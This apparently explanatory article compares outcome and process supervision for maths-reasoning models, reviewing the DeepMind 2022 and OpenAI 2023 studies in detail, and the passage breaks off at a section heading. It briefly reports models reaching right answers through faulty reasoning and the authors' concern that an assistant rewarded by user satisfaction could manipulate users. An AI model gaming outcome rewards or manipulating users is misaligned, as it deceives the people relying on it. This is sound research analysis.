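# Outcome supervision versus process supervision for reasoning models: the 2022–2023 comparisons and what changes when compute is matched

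## What is being compared: rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Outcome supervision and process supervision are two ways of giving feedback to a language model that solves problems in written steps. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on whether the final answer is correct, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. The choice affects cost, because a computer can check a final answer against an answer key, while steps have usually needed a human reader. It also affects what the model learns, because wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer. Two studies made the comparison well known. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) found the two about equal on final answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) found process supervision clearly better. Whether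 these results conflict depends a good deal on what each team supervised and which labels it used.

### Generators and reward models

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from all the text so far. When prompted for a worked solution, it writes intermediate results before the answer, and these become part of the text it uses to compute the rest. The written steps, including the final answer, make up the reasoning trace. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a six-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of problems when trained to show its working and 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer.

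The generator is the model that writes the solutions. It samples tokens at random, so repeated runs on the same problem usually give different solutions, some right and some wrong. A reward model is a second model that takes a problem and a solution and outputs a score, normally an estimate of the probability that the solution, or a step of it, is correct.

A reward model can choose among solutions. Best-of-N samples N solutions from the generator and keeps the one with the highest score. The usual alternative, majority voting, keeps the most common final answer among N sampled solutions and needs no reward model. Suppose five samples end in the answers 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4, and a reward model scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Majority voting returns 4 and best-of-5 returns 5. A hybrid method weights each solution's vote by its score, so 5 wins here by 1.5 to 1.0.

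Majority voting is hard to beat. In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) sampled 100 solutions per problem from OpenAI's code-davinci-002. They got 80.0% of grade-school word problems right by majority voting, 65.9% by taking the solution the verifier scored highest, and 82.3% by weighting each vote by its verifier score. Uesato and colleagues used the weighted vote whenever they had a reward model. Lightman and colleagues used plain best-of-N because they found that weighting brought no noticeable gain.

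The other use of a reward model is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The generator writes solutions, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring solutions more likely. Uesato and colleagues used a simple form of this, expert iteration, which samples many solutions, keeps the best by some criterion, trains the generator to imitate them, and repeats. Because reinforcement learning changes the generator, even a single attempt should be better, whereas best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged and needs N samples for every new problem.

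Supervision can be applied to the reward model or directly to the generator, with no reward model involved. Uesato and colleagues trained one generator to imitate solutions written by people, which they count as process supervision because the training text spells out every step. They trained another only on its own solutions that reached the right answer, which is pure outcome supervision. They also trained reward models of both kinds and combined them with these generators. Their main finding, that the two forms of supervision give similar final-answer error, comes from comparing the two generators.

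Lightman and colleagues made a narrower comparison. They fixed one generator at each model scale, applied the supervision being compared only to the reward model, and judged each reward model by its best-of-N results. They deliberately left out reinforcement learning. So "process supervision" mostly means imitating worked solutions in the 2022 headline result, but step labels for a reward model in the 2023 one.

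### The labels

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels on final answers, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on steps. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, give a compact notation. For a problem q and a solution x made of steps x₁, x₂ and so on:

- ORM(q, x) = the probability that the final answer in x is correct
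- PRM([q, x₁…xₜ₋₁], xₜ) = the probability that step t is correct, given the problem and the steps before it

The ORMs in both studies are trained to make predictions throughout a solution, after every step in Uesato and colleagues and after every token in Lightman and colleagues. Every position in a solution has the same label, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

Uesato and colleagues' PRM label for each step indicates whether the steps so far are correct. Annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that one would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before it counts as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect.

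In an invented example, a school buys 6 boxes of 20 pencils, keeps 30 pencils for the teachers, and shares the rest equally among 3 classes of 10 pupils. If each pupil already had 2 pencils, how many does each have now? The answer is 5. Three solutions follow with their labels, where 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect.

| | Solution A: all steps right | Solution B: error at step 3, wrong answer | Solution C: error at step 3, right answer |
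|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 × 20 = 120 pencils | 6 × 20 = 120 pencils | 6 × 20 = 120 pencils |
| Step 2 | 120 − 30 = 90 to share | 120 − 30 = 90 to share | 120 − 30 = 90 to share |
| Step 3 | 90 ÷ 3 = 30 per class | 90 ÷ 3 = 20 per class | 90 ÷ 10 = 9 per class |
| Step 4 | 30 ÷ 10 = 3 per pupil | 20 ÷ 10 = 2 per pupil | 9 ÷ 3 = 3 per pupil |
| Step 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| ORM labels | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
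| PRM labels | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

For solution A, the two kinds of label give the same information. For solution B, the ORM labels show only that there is an error, while the PRM labels also show where it is. For solution C, the two kinds of label contradict each other. The solution falsely claims that each class gets 9 pencils, but the next step divides by the other number, and the answer is right because the order of the two divisions doesn't matter. A solution like this, which reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning and so is labeled "correct", is a false positive.

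Real models also reach correct answers through faulty steps. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a shop aims to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 65, and the question is how far short it fell. The model, whose training had rewarded only final answers, listed the right sales figures but added them up to 55 instead of 65, and got 120 − 55 = 65. It then treated this 65 as the number sold and computed 120 − 65 = 55, which is the correct answer.

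Step 4 of solution B correctly divides 20 by 10 to get 2, and it gets a 0 only because it builds on a wrong number. Lightman and colleagues avoid having to judge such steps by supervising only up to the first incorrect step, so solutions B and C would each get 1, 1, 0 and no further labels. They did this to keep the labelling effort similar for the two methods and not to widen the information advantage that step labels already have. They also let annotators mark a step as neutral when it was ambiguous, for example technically valid but a poor idea.

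The labels also determine what a score on an unfinished solution means. Solutions A, B and C are identical up to the end of step 2, so the ORM receives the labels 1, 0 and 1 for the same text, and the prediction that fits them best is their average, two thirds. With many samples, this average approaches the share of solutions with this beginning that reach the right answer. The ORM's score is therefore a forecast that depends on how well the generator finishes solutions. The PRM receives 1, 1 and 1, and its score rates the steps already written. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) treat copying the final-answer label onto every step as one way to train a model that makes this kind of forecast. They consider it data-efficient but less accurate than sampling several continuations from each step and counting the successes.

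Best-of-N ranks solutions by a single score each. Lightman and colleagues use the ORM's prediction at the final token as its score. For the PRM, they multiply the step probabilities, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, and lowering one of them to 0.30 gives 0.24. Multiplying also makes long solutions score lower even when every step looks equally good (ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60). They also tried using the lowest step score, which avoids this, but the product did best.

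### Two ways of counting errors

Final-answer error is the share of problems that a method answers wrongly. Trace error is the share of *correctly answered* problems whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. If a model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly, and human readers find a wrong step in 8 of those 80 solutions, its final-answer error is 20% and its trace error is 10%.

Uesato and colleagues measure trace error only on solutions with correct answers, because an answer key can filter out wrong answers but faulty reasoning behind a right answer is much harder to catch. That faulty reasoning does harm in a setting like teaching. Measuring trace error takes a lot of human labor, since people have to read the solutions of every model under test. Also, two models with different final-answer error have their trace error measured over different sets of problems.

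Lightman and colleagues report only the share of problems whose selected solution has the right final answer. Solution C counts as a success on that measure, so rejecting it does not raise a PRM's score. Their results can therefore show an advantage for process supervision only if it leads to more correct final answers.

### GSM8K and MATH

The 2022 study used GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 word problems by human writers that Cobbe and colleagues released with their 2021 paper. It has 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6. Every problem comes with a written solution in ordinary language, so the DeepMind team could train a generator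 on worked steps without first collecting any. All the answers are whole numbers, which makes them easy to check.

The 2023 study used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems across several subjects and levels of difficulty. Its answers can also be checked by computer, but the problems are much harder. In one of the easier ones, from the pre-algebra part, a player spins a wheel numbered 1 to 20, lists the factors of the result other than the number itself, makes a new wheel from that list, and repeats until no numbers remain. The solver must find the largest possible number of spins if the first result is 20, which is four (for example, 20, 10, 2, 1). The problem doesn't specify which operation to do next, so a solution can fail because of a poor choice of approach as well as a calculation error.

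To get more training data, Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into their training set and tested on the remaining 500, which later papers call MATH-500. GSM8K is still much easier than MATH. Using best-of-N with a seven-billion-parameter generator and five kinds of reward model, Chen and colleagues got 91% to 93% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 58% to 63% of MATH-500. Scores as high as those on GSM8K leave little room for one form of supervision to outperform another, so recent comparisons that rest on GSM8K alone call for caution.

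### Where the distinction came from

Cobbe and colleagues trained an ORM before the term existed and called it a verifier. They trained a generator briefly on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier on these labels. At test time they sampled 100 solutions and kept the one the verifier scored highest. A six-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The verifier eventually did better when it made a prediction after every token rather than only at the end. The team suspected that this pushed it to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising answers. Predicting after every token is close to scoring steps, but the labels still depended only on the final answer, and the team noted that some would be false positives.

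Li and colleagues labeled steps without human annotators. When a solution has a wrong answer, their method compares each intermediate result with the results in solutions to the same problem that reach the right answer. The first step with no match, and everything after it, counts as wrong. On the pencil problem, this would label solution B just as a human would, since no correct solution is likely to contain "20 per class". It would miss the error in solution C because it treats every step of a solution with the right answer as correct, so "9 per class" would be added to the accepted results.

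The terms come from "Supervise Process, not Outcomes", a post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun published in April 2022 by Ought (2022), the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit. The post places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from those built from steps that people can understand, with each step supervised directly, to those optimised end to end on final results. It argues for the process end mainly because outcome measures can be gamed and, for long-range questions, are often unavailable. Stuhlmüller and Byun gave most of the credit for these ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Uesato was later first author of the DeepMind study, which credits the post for the framing and describes itself as, to its authors' knowledge, the first empirical paper to discuss it.

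Ought was considering search engines, literature reviews and business advice, where a "step" might be an action with effects in the world. In GSM8K, the steps are only lines of reasoning. Uesato and colleagues expected outcome and process feedback to agree more closely in maths than elsewhere, because a wrong step in a maths problem usually makes the final answer wrong.

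## The 2022 DeepMind comparison on grade-school maths

Uesato and colleagues built all their generators and reward models from one 70-billion-parameter base model. It was a weak starting point for maths. With five worked examples in its prompt, it got 77.7% of the GSM8K test problems wrong on a single attempt, and 41.5% wrong under majority voting over 96 samples. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues point out in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, a shorter workshop version of the study, that Li and colleagues, who held the previous record, had started from Codex, a model better suited to maths. Codex had a prompted error of 23.3%.

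The team held back 256 training problems for validation, trained on the other 7,118 and tested on 1,319. (The figure of 1,000 test problems given earlier is Cobbe and colleagues' round number.)

### Two starting points

The first generator was the unmodified base model, prompted with five random training problems and their solutions. All methods that start from it are close to pure outcome supervision, because they use no written solutions beyond those five and no human judgements of individual steps.

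The second way was supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's written solutions, the study's basic form of process supervision. The team trained for 70 updates of 256 solutions each, a little over two passes through the data, and stopped when the loss on the validation problems began to rise.

Outcome supervision requires labellers to write a final answer of one to four tokens per problem, while process supervision requires a written solution of hundreds of tokens.

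### Expert iteration

All the reinforcement learning in the study is expert iteration, the cycle of sampling solutions, selecting good ones and training the generator to imitate them. Earlier researchers had used it for the game of Go. The team ran five rounds and compared three selection rules:

- **Final-answer RL** samples 96 full solutions to each training problem and keeps those that reach the right answer. Zelikman and colleagues had proposed this earlier in 2022 under the name Self-Taught Reasoner.
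- **ORM-based RL** also samples 96 full solutions, but keeps the one that the outcome reward model scores highest.
- **PRM-based RL** works one step at a time. It samples 96 candidates for the first step, keeps the one with the highest PRM score, samples 96 candidates for the second step, and goes on until it reaches a final answer or 15 steps.

Solution C to the pencil problem falsely claims that each class gets 9 pencils but still reaches the right answer, so it always passes the final-answer rule. Whether it passes the ORM rule depends on what the ORM has learned about bad steps. Under the PRM rule, the false step would have to outscore 95 alternatives as soon as it appeared.

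When it started from the prompted model, final-answer RL kept every solution with a right answer. Each round started again from the base model and used only the newest samples, because the team did not want to teach the many wrong steps in the early ones. When it started from the fine-tuned model, it kept one random right-answer solution per problem, and the training set grew from round to round.

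Expert iteration is simple but may be weaker than what came later. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as "more off-policy" than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that learns from samples drawn from the generator as it changes. *Echo Chamber* (2025) found that expert iteration consistently did worse than PPO in experiments on 150-million-parameter models, even with a comparable number of training samples. Those models are much smaller than DeepMind's, but the result is a reason not to treat the 2022 figures as the limit of what either kind of feedback can do in reinforcement learning.

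### Where the step labels came from

The ORM learned from 96 automatically checked solutions per problem. For the PRM, annotators looked for the first major mistake in each solution, using GSM8K's solution as a reference.

Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed a test that required them to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. The team later dropped the labels from four of them, who often disagreed with the others and usually turned out to be wrong. That left 9,856 labelled steps from 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time.

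The annotation budget was small, so the team focused on hard problems, labelling three solutions per problem and using only problems that the fine-tuned generator got wrong under majority voting. Because there was so little data, the team also initialized the PRM with the ORM's weights, so the two reward models are not fully independent. The team first asked annotators to write a corrected step as well, but dropped this because the instruction was hard to make precise and the corrections often followed GSM8K's solution too closely when the model was using another valid approach.

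### Final answers

In the main results below, "reranking" means using a reward model to choose among the 96 test samples by the weighted vote described earlier.

| Generator | Choice among 96 samples | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Majority voting | 41.5% | not measured |
| Prompted + final-answer RL | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Fine-tuned + final-answer RL | Majority voting | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
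| Fine-tuned | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Prompted | ORM reranking | 27.8% | not measured |
| Prompted + final-answer RL | ORM reranking | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Fine-tuned + final-answer RL | ORM reranking | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Fine-tuned | ORM reranking | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Fine-tuned | PRM reranking | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Prompted + ORM-based RL | ORM reranking | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
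| Fine-tuned + ORM-based RL | ORM reranking | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Fine-tuned + PRM-based RL | PRM reranking | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The claim that outcome and process supervision perform about equally is based on comparing final-answer RL from the prompted model, which has an error rate of 23.5%, with fine-tuning on written solutions, which has an error rate of 22.3%. When an ORM chooses among the samples, both error rates fall substantially and remain close, at 16.6% and 14.8%. On the same fine-tuned generator, replacing the ORM with the PRM lowers the error rate from 14.8% to 14.1%. Using the ORM and PRM in reinforcement learning gives error rates of 12.7% and 12.9%, respectively.

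Other choices mattered far more than the kind of feedback. Zelikman and colleagues' version of final-answer RL, on a six-billion-parameter model, had an error of 89.3% on the same dataset, compared with 23.5% in the DeepMind study. Adding a reward model at test time cut either generator's error by about seven points. The DeepMind team also tried Li and colleagues' automatic step labels, which are made by comparing intermediate numbers with those in solutions that reached the right answer. These gave an error of 15.9%, slightly worse than human step labels or outcome labels.

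The tie also depends on voting over 96 samples. When each generator writes just one solution, taking the most probable token at every point, the prompted model after final-answer RL gets 36.4% wrong and the fine-tuned model 41.1%. Starting from the fine-tuned model, ORM-based RL gets 31.2% wrong and PRM-based RL 34.4%. Someone who could generate only one solution per problem would therefore have had reason to prefer the outcome-supervised generators. However, the final-answer RL generator needed extra computation during training, when it sampled 96 solutions to every problem in each round.

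### How much of the difference is noise

An error rate of 14.8% measured on 1,319 test problems has a standard error of √(0.148 × 0.852 / 1,319), or about one percentage point. The next table applies this formula to the four comparisons. Its last column gives the standard error of each gap, assuming the two measurements are independent.

| Comparison | Outcome | Process | Gap in problems | Gap in points | Standard error of gap |
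|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer RL vs fine-tuning, majority voting | 23.5% | 22.3% | 16 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| The same generators, ORM reranking | 16.6% | 14.8% | 24 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| ORM vs PRM reranking of the fine-tuned generator | 14.8% | 14.1% | 9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| ORM-based vs PRM-based RL | 12.7% | 12.9% | 3 | −0.2 | 1.3 |

None of the gaps reaches two standard errors when the measurements are treated as independent. Every method faces the same problems, though, so a paired test would be more sensitive. On that test, the nine-problem gap between ORM and PRM reranking would reach two standard errors only if there were about 20 or fewer problems that one method got right and the other got wrong. The study does not report that number.

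These figures rule out a large difference between the two methods on this dataset, but they don't prove that the methods are equal. In the second comparison, the data are about as consistent with a true four-point advantage for process supervision as with a small disadvantage. At this level of error, a four-point improvement would be worth having.

The first two comparisons slightly favour the outcome-supervised generator, because the team ran five rounds of expert iteration and reported the one with the lowest final-answer error on the test set. For the fine-tuned generator, the team used validation data to decide when to stop training. If the five rounds were equally good and their errors independent, the best would look about 1.2 standard errors better than it really was, or a little over a point. Successive rounds surely share many mistakes, so the real effect is probably smaller, but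 it is still comparable to the gap. The effect should roughly cancel in the comparison of ORM-based with PRM-based RL, because both sides had the same advantage.

### Right answers with wrong steps

The methods differ more in trace errors than in final answers. Without a reward model, 19.8% of the correct answers from the prompted model trained with final-answer RL contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the fine-tuned model. With reranking, the rate was 12.4% for the prompted model, while the fine-tuned model's was 4.4% with an outcome reward model (ORM) and 3.5% with a process reward model (PRM).

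In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask two times whenever he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The generator trained by final-answer RL works out 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", adds that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, the correct answer. The authors picked this example because its reasoning is so bad. Both multiplications are correct, and training that checks only the final answer does not penalize the faulty sentences around them.

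To measure trace error, two annotators each read 200 solutions with correct answers from each of ten models. The percentage in the first table is the average of their verdicts. The lower end of each range counts only solutions that both annotators marked as faulty, and the upper end counts solutions that at least one of them marked as faulty.

The ranges are wide because the annotators often disagreed. They gave the same verdict on 87% of the solutions, but most solutions were sound, so two people who marked errors almost at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34, compared with 0.915 on the training labels. The team's explanation is that wrong answers usually come from a fairly obvious mistake, while a mistake on the way to a right answer can be a matter of opinion. The study prints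 five randomly selected trace errors, and the team considers one of them a correct solution that the annotator rejected because of a blank step.

For the two generators without a reward model, the low ends of the ranges, 7.9% and 4.8%, correspond to about 16 and 10 solutions in 200 that both annotators marked as faulty. The high ends correspond to about 63 and 36. The outcome-supervised generator does worse at both ends, and the gap of 8.4 points between the averages is a little over two standard errors. I would trust the direction of the difference but have little confidence in its exact size.

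The rates at the bottom of the table rest on far fewer flawed solutions. For the fine-tuned generator with PRM reranking, both annotators found fault with only one solution. The differences between 3.4%, 3.5%, 3.8% and 4.4% amount to one or two solutions, too few to rank the methods.

After ORM-based RL, the prompted model had a trace error of 5.5%, less than half that of the model trained by final-answer RL (12.4%), with ORM reranking in both cases. It used no step labels and no written solutions beyond the five in its first prompt. Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error needs either process feedback or a reward model that imitates it, and they count the ORM as such a model. Some caution is needed here too, because the whole improvement lies in solutions that only one of the two annotators marked as faulty, which fell from about 21% to 6%. The share that both marked as faulty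 did not fall (2.1% before, 2.6% after).

Final-answer RL does not always lead to bad reasoning. Starting from the fine-tuned model and with ORM reranking, it had a trace error of 3.7%, within the 3.5% to 4.4% range of the process-supervised methods. Without reranking, it lowered the fine-tuned model's final-answer error from 22.3% to 20.2%. Trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, but that difference is too small to distinguish from noise in a sample of 200 solutions.

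### Why a model trained on outcomes learned to judge steps

An ORM can reduce trace error only if it scores sound reasoning higher among solutions that reach the same answer, but its training labels are the same for every solution with the right answer. To see what the ORM had learned, the team compared its predictions with human labels on 162 validation solutions, 913 steps in all. Its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched the correctness of the final answer, which it was trained to predict, only 77% of the time.

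This is partly because of how the labels work. The outcome labels mark even the first two steps of solution B to the pencil problem as incorrect, although both are sound, so a model that agreed with them would have to predict the mistake before it happened. A model that detects mistakes only once they appear will match the step labels better.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the result also holds at the last step. There the two kinds of label differ only when the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong, and the ORM's predictions still agreed more with the step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier to learn than working out the right answer internally and comparing it with the one given. ORM reranking cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, which supports their view, since a model that checked only final answers could not have produced that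 drop.

They warn against generalising, because the effect may depend on how much harder it is for the model to find the answer without the reasoning, and on the fact that wrong steps rarely lead to right answers in maths. Where wrong steps often lead to right answers, outcome labels would train a model to rate those steps as correct.

Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, trained ORMs on generators with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These ORMs classified 74% and 73% of GSM8K steps correctly, where guessing would get about half. The reference labels came from sampling completions of each step instead of from human readers, so these figures are not directly comparable with DeepMind's 85%. The ORMs were too pessimistic because their scores forecast the generator's success. If the generator usually fails at division, for example, the ORM gives a division problem a low score before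 the first step. On SVAMP, a set of easier word problems, the larger ORM classified 85% of steps correctly. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that ORMs approximate step labels well only when the generator is strong relative to the task, a description that fits a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, tested models on ProcessBench, a benchmark that requires a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or declare it free of errors. They trained a four-billion-parameter model as each of two earlier kinds of reward model that derive step scores from outcome labels. With the larger of two training sets (197,000 labelled examples), these scored 45.3 and 41.5 out of 100. The same model scored 63.8 without this training when they asked it to judge the steps.

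Their own method, trained only on outcome labels, did far better. The judge first writes an assessment of the solution, then labels each step and gives a verdict on the answer, and reinforcement learning rewards only a correct verdict. With 3,200 labelled solutions, the score of a model already trained to reason at length rose from 60.3 to 85.2. When they removed the written assessment from a related model, the gain shrank from 13.9 points to 0.7. A judge seems to learn to assess steps from outcome labels only if it works through the steps.

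Fan and colleagues also give a condition for when this should happen:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

Z is the written assessment, Y the true step labels, D whether the answer is right, and R what the judge's network has computed before it starts to write. The left side is the information the assessment must contain about the steps. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the judge writes anything, H_b(P_e) is a penalty that grows with the judge's error rate P_e (for rates up to one half), and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty that would remain if one also knew which steps were right. In maths the last term is small, since sound steps nearly always lead to the right answer. Uesato and colleagues thought this property might make their result special.

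Results outside maths are consistent with this. On tasks where a model uses tools over several turns, three models improved at finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points, and Fan and colleagues attribute the limited gain to a looser link between single steps and success. The effect can fail even within maths, where one of their weaker models quickly improved at judging the final answer, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined.

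### Declining to answer, harder problems and choosing step by step

Uesato and colleagues also let their models decline to answer when the reward model gave the chosen solution a low score. For the fine-tuned generator with PRM reranking, the error was 14.1% when it answered every problem, 2.7% when it declined 30% of them, and 1.5% when it declined half. At the 30% rate, the model withheld about 396 answers, of which about 161 would have been wrong and 235 right. About 25 of the 923 answers it gave were wrong.

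The kind of feedback affected how much abstaining reduced error. When the models abstained on 30% of questions, the fine-tuned generator's error fell by a factor of five with either reward model, while that of the generator trained by final-answer RL fell by only a factor of three. The authors think a reward model can better judge how much to trust a solution when its steps are reliable, but say this needs more investigation.

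On the 633 pre-algebra problems in MATH that have no diagrams, the kind of supervision made no visible difference. The models had no training on these problems, and all of them got between 63% and 68% wrong, with a standard error of about two points. ORM-based RL did best and PRM reranking did worst, but the gap between them is less than two standard errors of the difference. Google's Minerva, a larger model with more maths training, got 29% of pre-algebra problems wrong.

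Choosing the best candidate after every step, which seems the most natural way to use a PRM, gave worse results at test time than reranking whole solutions. It raised final-answer error by one to two points in early experiments, and a later note in the study puts the increase at about one point with the PRM and three with the ORM. Uesato read through problems that only whole-solution reranking solved and found that the generator often got stuck at some step. A valid next step existed, but none of the candidates contained it, and often they all made the same mistake. When the generator wrote whole solutions, small early variations gave it more ways around the difficulty.

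The tie between ORM-based and PRM-based RL is hard to interpret because the two methods differed in both reward model and search procedure. PRM-based RL used the step-by-step search that did worse at test time, which might have cancelled out some advantage of the PRM. The study has no experiment that separates the effect of the reward model from that of the search procedure.

### The limits its authors set

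Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere. Outcome feedback can also work where people don't know how to do the task. A system can learn to lay out a computer chip from measurements of power use and area, while judging each step of the design would take expert knowledge. In question answering, a correct answer is of little use to a reader who can't see the sources behind it.

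Their safety argument for process feedback rests on cases where, unlike in maths, bad behaviour can be rewarded. For example, an assistant that learns from user satisfaction might raise its score by manipulating the user. They also note that the written steps need not reflect how the network reaches its answer, so a low trace error shows only that the text is sound.

About six months later, Lightman and colleagues attributed the tie to scale. In their own experiments, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and they think the DeepMind team had compared something similar. This is plausible, since the 2022 PRM was trained on 1,560 human-labelled solutions, while outcome supervision used 96 automatically graded solutions for every training problem.

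## The 2023 OpenAI comparison on competition maths

Lightman and colleagues started from a more capable base model than the DeepMind study did, used the harder MATH problems instead of GSM8K, and collected about 80 times as many human step labels. They also tested only reward models, keeping the generator fixed and judging each reward model by its best-of-N choices. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement released with the study, opens by describing a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", but only the reward model received feedback on steps.

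### The models and PRM800K

The large-scale models all started from the base version of GPT-4, before any training on human preferences. OpenAI first trained it further on MathMix, a collection of about 1.5 billion tokens of maths problems, solutions and discussion. It then had the model solve MATH training problems, kept the solutions with the right final answer, and trained the generator on these for a single pass. This was meant only to teach the generator to put each step on its own line, so that its solutions were easy to split. But DeepMind's final-answer RL selects solutions by the same rule, so the generator did get one light round of outcome supervision.

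PRM800K is the team's published dataset of human step labels. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team collected 1,085,590 labels but discarded those for quality-control items and for solutions that a labeller could not finish.

At first, labellers rated several alternative next steps at each point in a solution, and wrote their own step if all the alternatives were bad. This was slow, because solutions often went through many reasonable steps without making progress. After about 40,000 labels, the team switched to complete solutions written in advance, which labellers checked only as far as the first wrong step. The labellers knew the correct final answer but, unlike DeepMind's annotators, did not see a worked solution, because the team did not want to steer them towards one method. To qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75%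 of 30 test items, and the team removed people whose labelling quality later fell.

Labelers stopped at the first error partly to keep the human effort similar for process and outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues argue that a person judging a whole solution without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway. But MATH has an answer key, so the outcome labels in this study needed no human reader. The argument holds for fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

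The team mostly chose to label "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM scored highly although the final answer was wrong. The PRM must have scored at least one step of such a solution wrongly, so human labels on it should be useful for training. They collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended up correct, though 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct. They trained the ORM on a larger set of ordinary samples, 100 per problem, that did not overlap with PRM800K.

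### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems. The PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of the problems, the ORM's on 72.4%, and the majority vote on 69.6%. The next table shows the gaps as numbers of problems, with errors calculated using the same formula as for the DeepMind results, treating the measurements as independent.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Gap in problems | Standard error of gap |
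|---|---|---|---|
| PRM vs ORM | 5.8 | 29 | 2.7 |
| PRM vs majority voting | 8.6 | 43 | 2.8 |
| ORM vs majority voting | 2.8 | 14 | 2.9 |

The PRM's lead over the ORM is a little over two standard errors, which is moderate evidence of a real difference. The ORM's lead over plain voting could easily be due to chance.

A paired test would again be more sensitive. If exactly one of the two reward models chose a right answer on D problems, the lead of 29 problems is 29/√D standard errors, which is 2.0 for D = 210 and 2.9 for D = 100. Both reward models choose from the same 1,860 solutions and presumably succeed on most of the easy problems, so D is probably well below 210 and the result is probably stronger than it appears from the table. The study does not report D, but the team released the scored test solutions, so anyone can count it.

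Neither calculation covers variation between training runs. The study reports one PRM and one ORM at this scale, so it doesn't show how much the gap would change if both were retrained. The error bands on its main graph show only how results vary with which of the 1,860 solutions are drawn.

In that graph, the PRM also leads at every value of N, and its lead grows with N. A possible explanation is that best-of-N picks the highest-scoring solution, which may be correct or may be a wrong one that the reward model overrates. Each extra sample adds another chance of either, so a reward model that overrates fewer wrong solutions gains more from a larger N.

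The PRM's headline score of 78.2% is the best result from four ways of combining step scores into a solution score, all compared on the test problems. The four methods use either the product or the minimum of the step scores and count neutral steps as either good or bad. The worst scored 77.4%, which is four fewer problems solved but still five points above the ORM. Lightman and colleagues call the overall result a "negative alignment tax" because the method they consider safer also solved more problems.

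The team picked the published examples by hand, so they illustrate kinds of success and failure by the PRM but not how common each is. In one, the task is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator reaches the answer, −√3, in about 0.1% of its attempts, or about two of the 1,860 solutions, and the PRM ranks a correct one at the top. Majority voting has almost no chance on a problem like this. In another, the PRM catches a solution that divides 91 by 3 and gets 31. It misses a subtler mistake in a problem where Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's and Bob then moves a random ball back. Each bag starts with one ball of each of five colours, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts five favourable outcomes out of 30, but Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from, so there are ten and the answer is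 1/3, not 1/6.

### Difficulty and fresh exam questions

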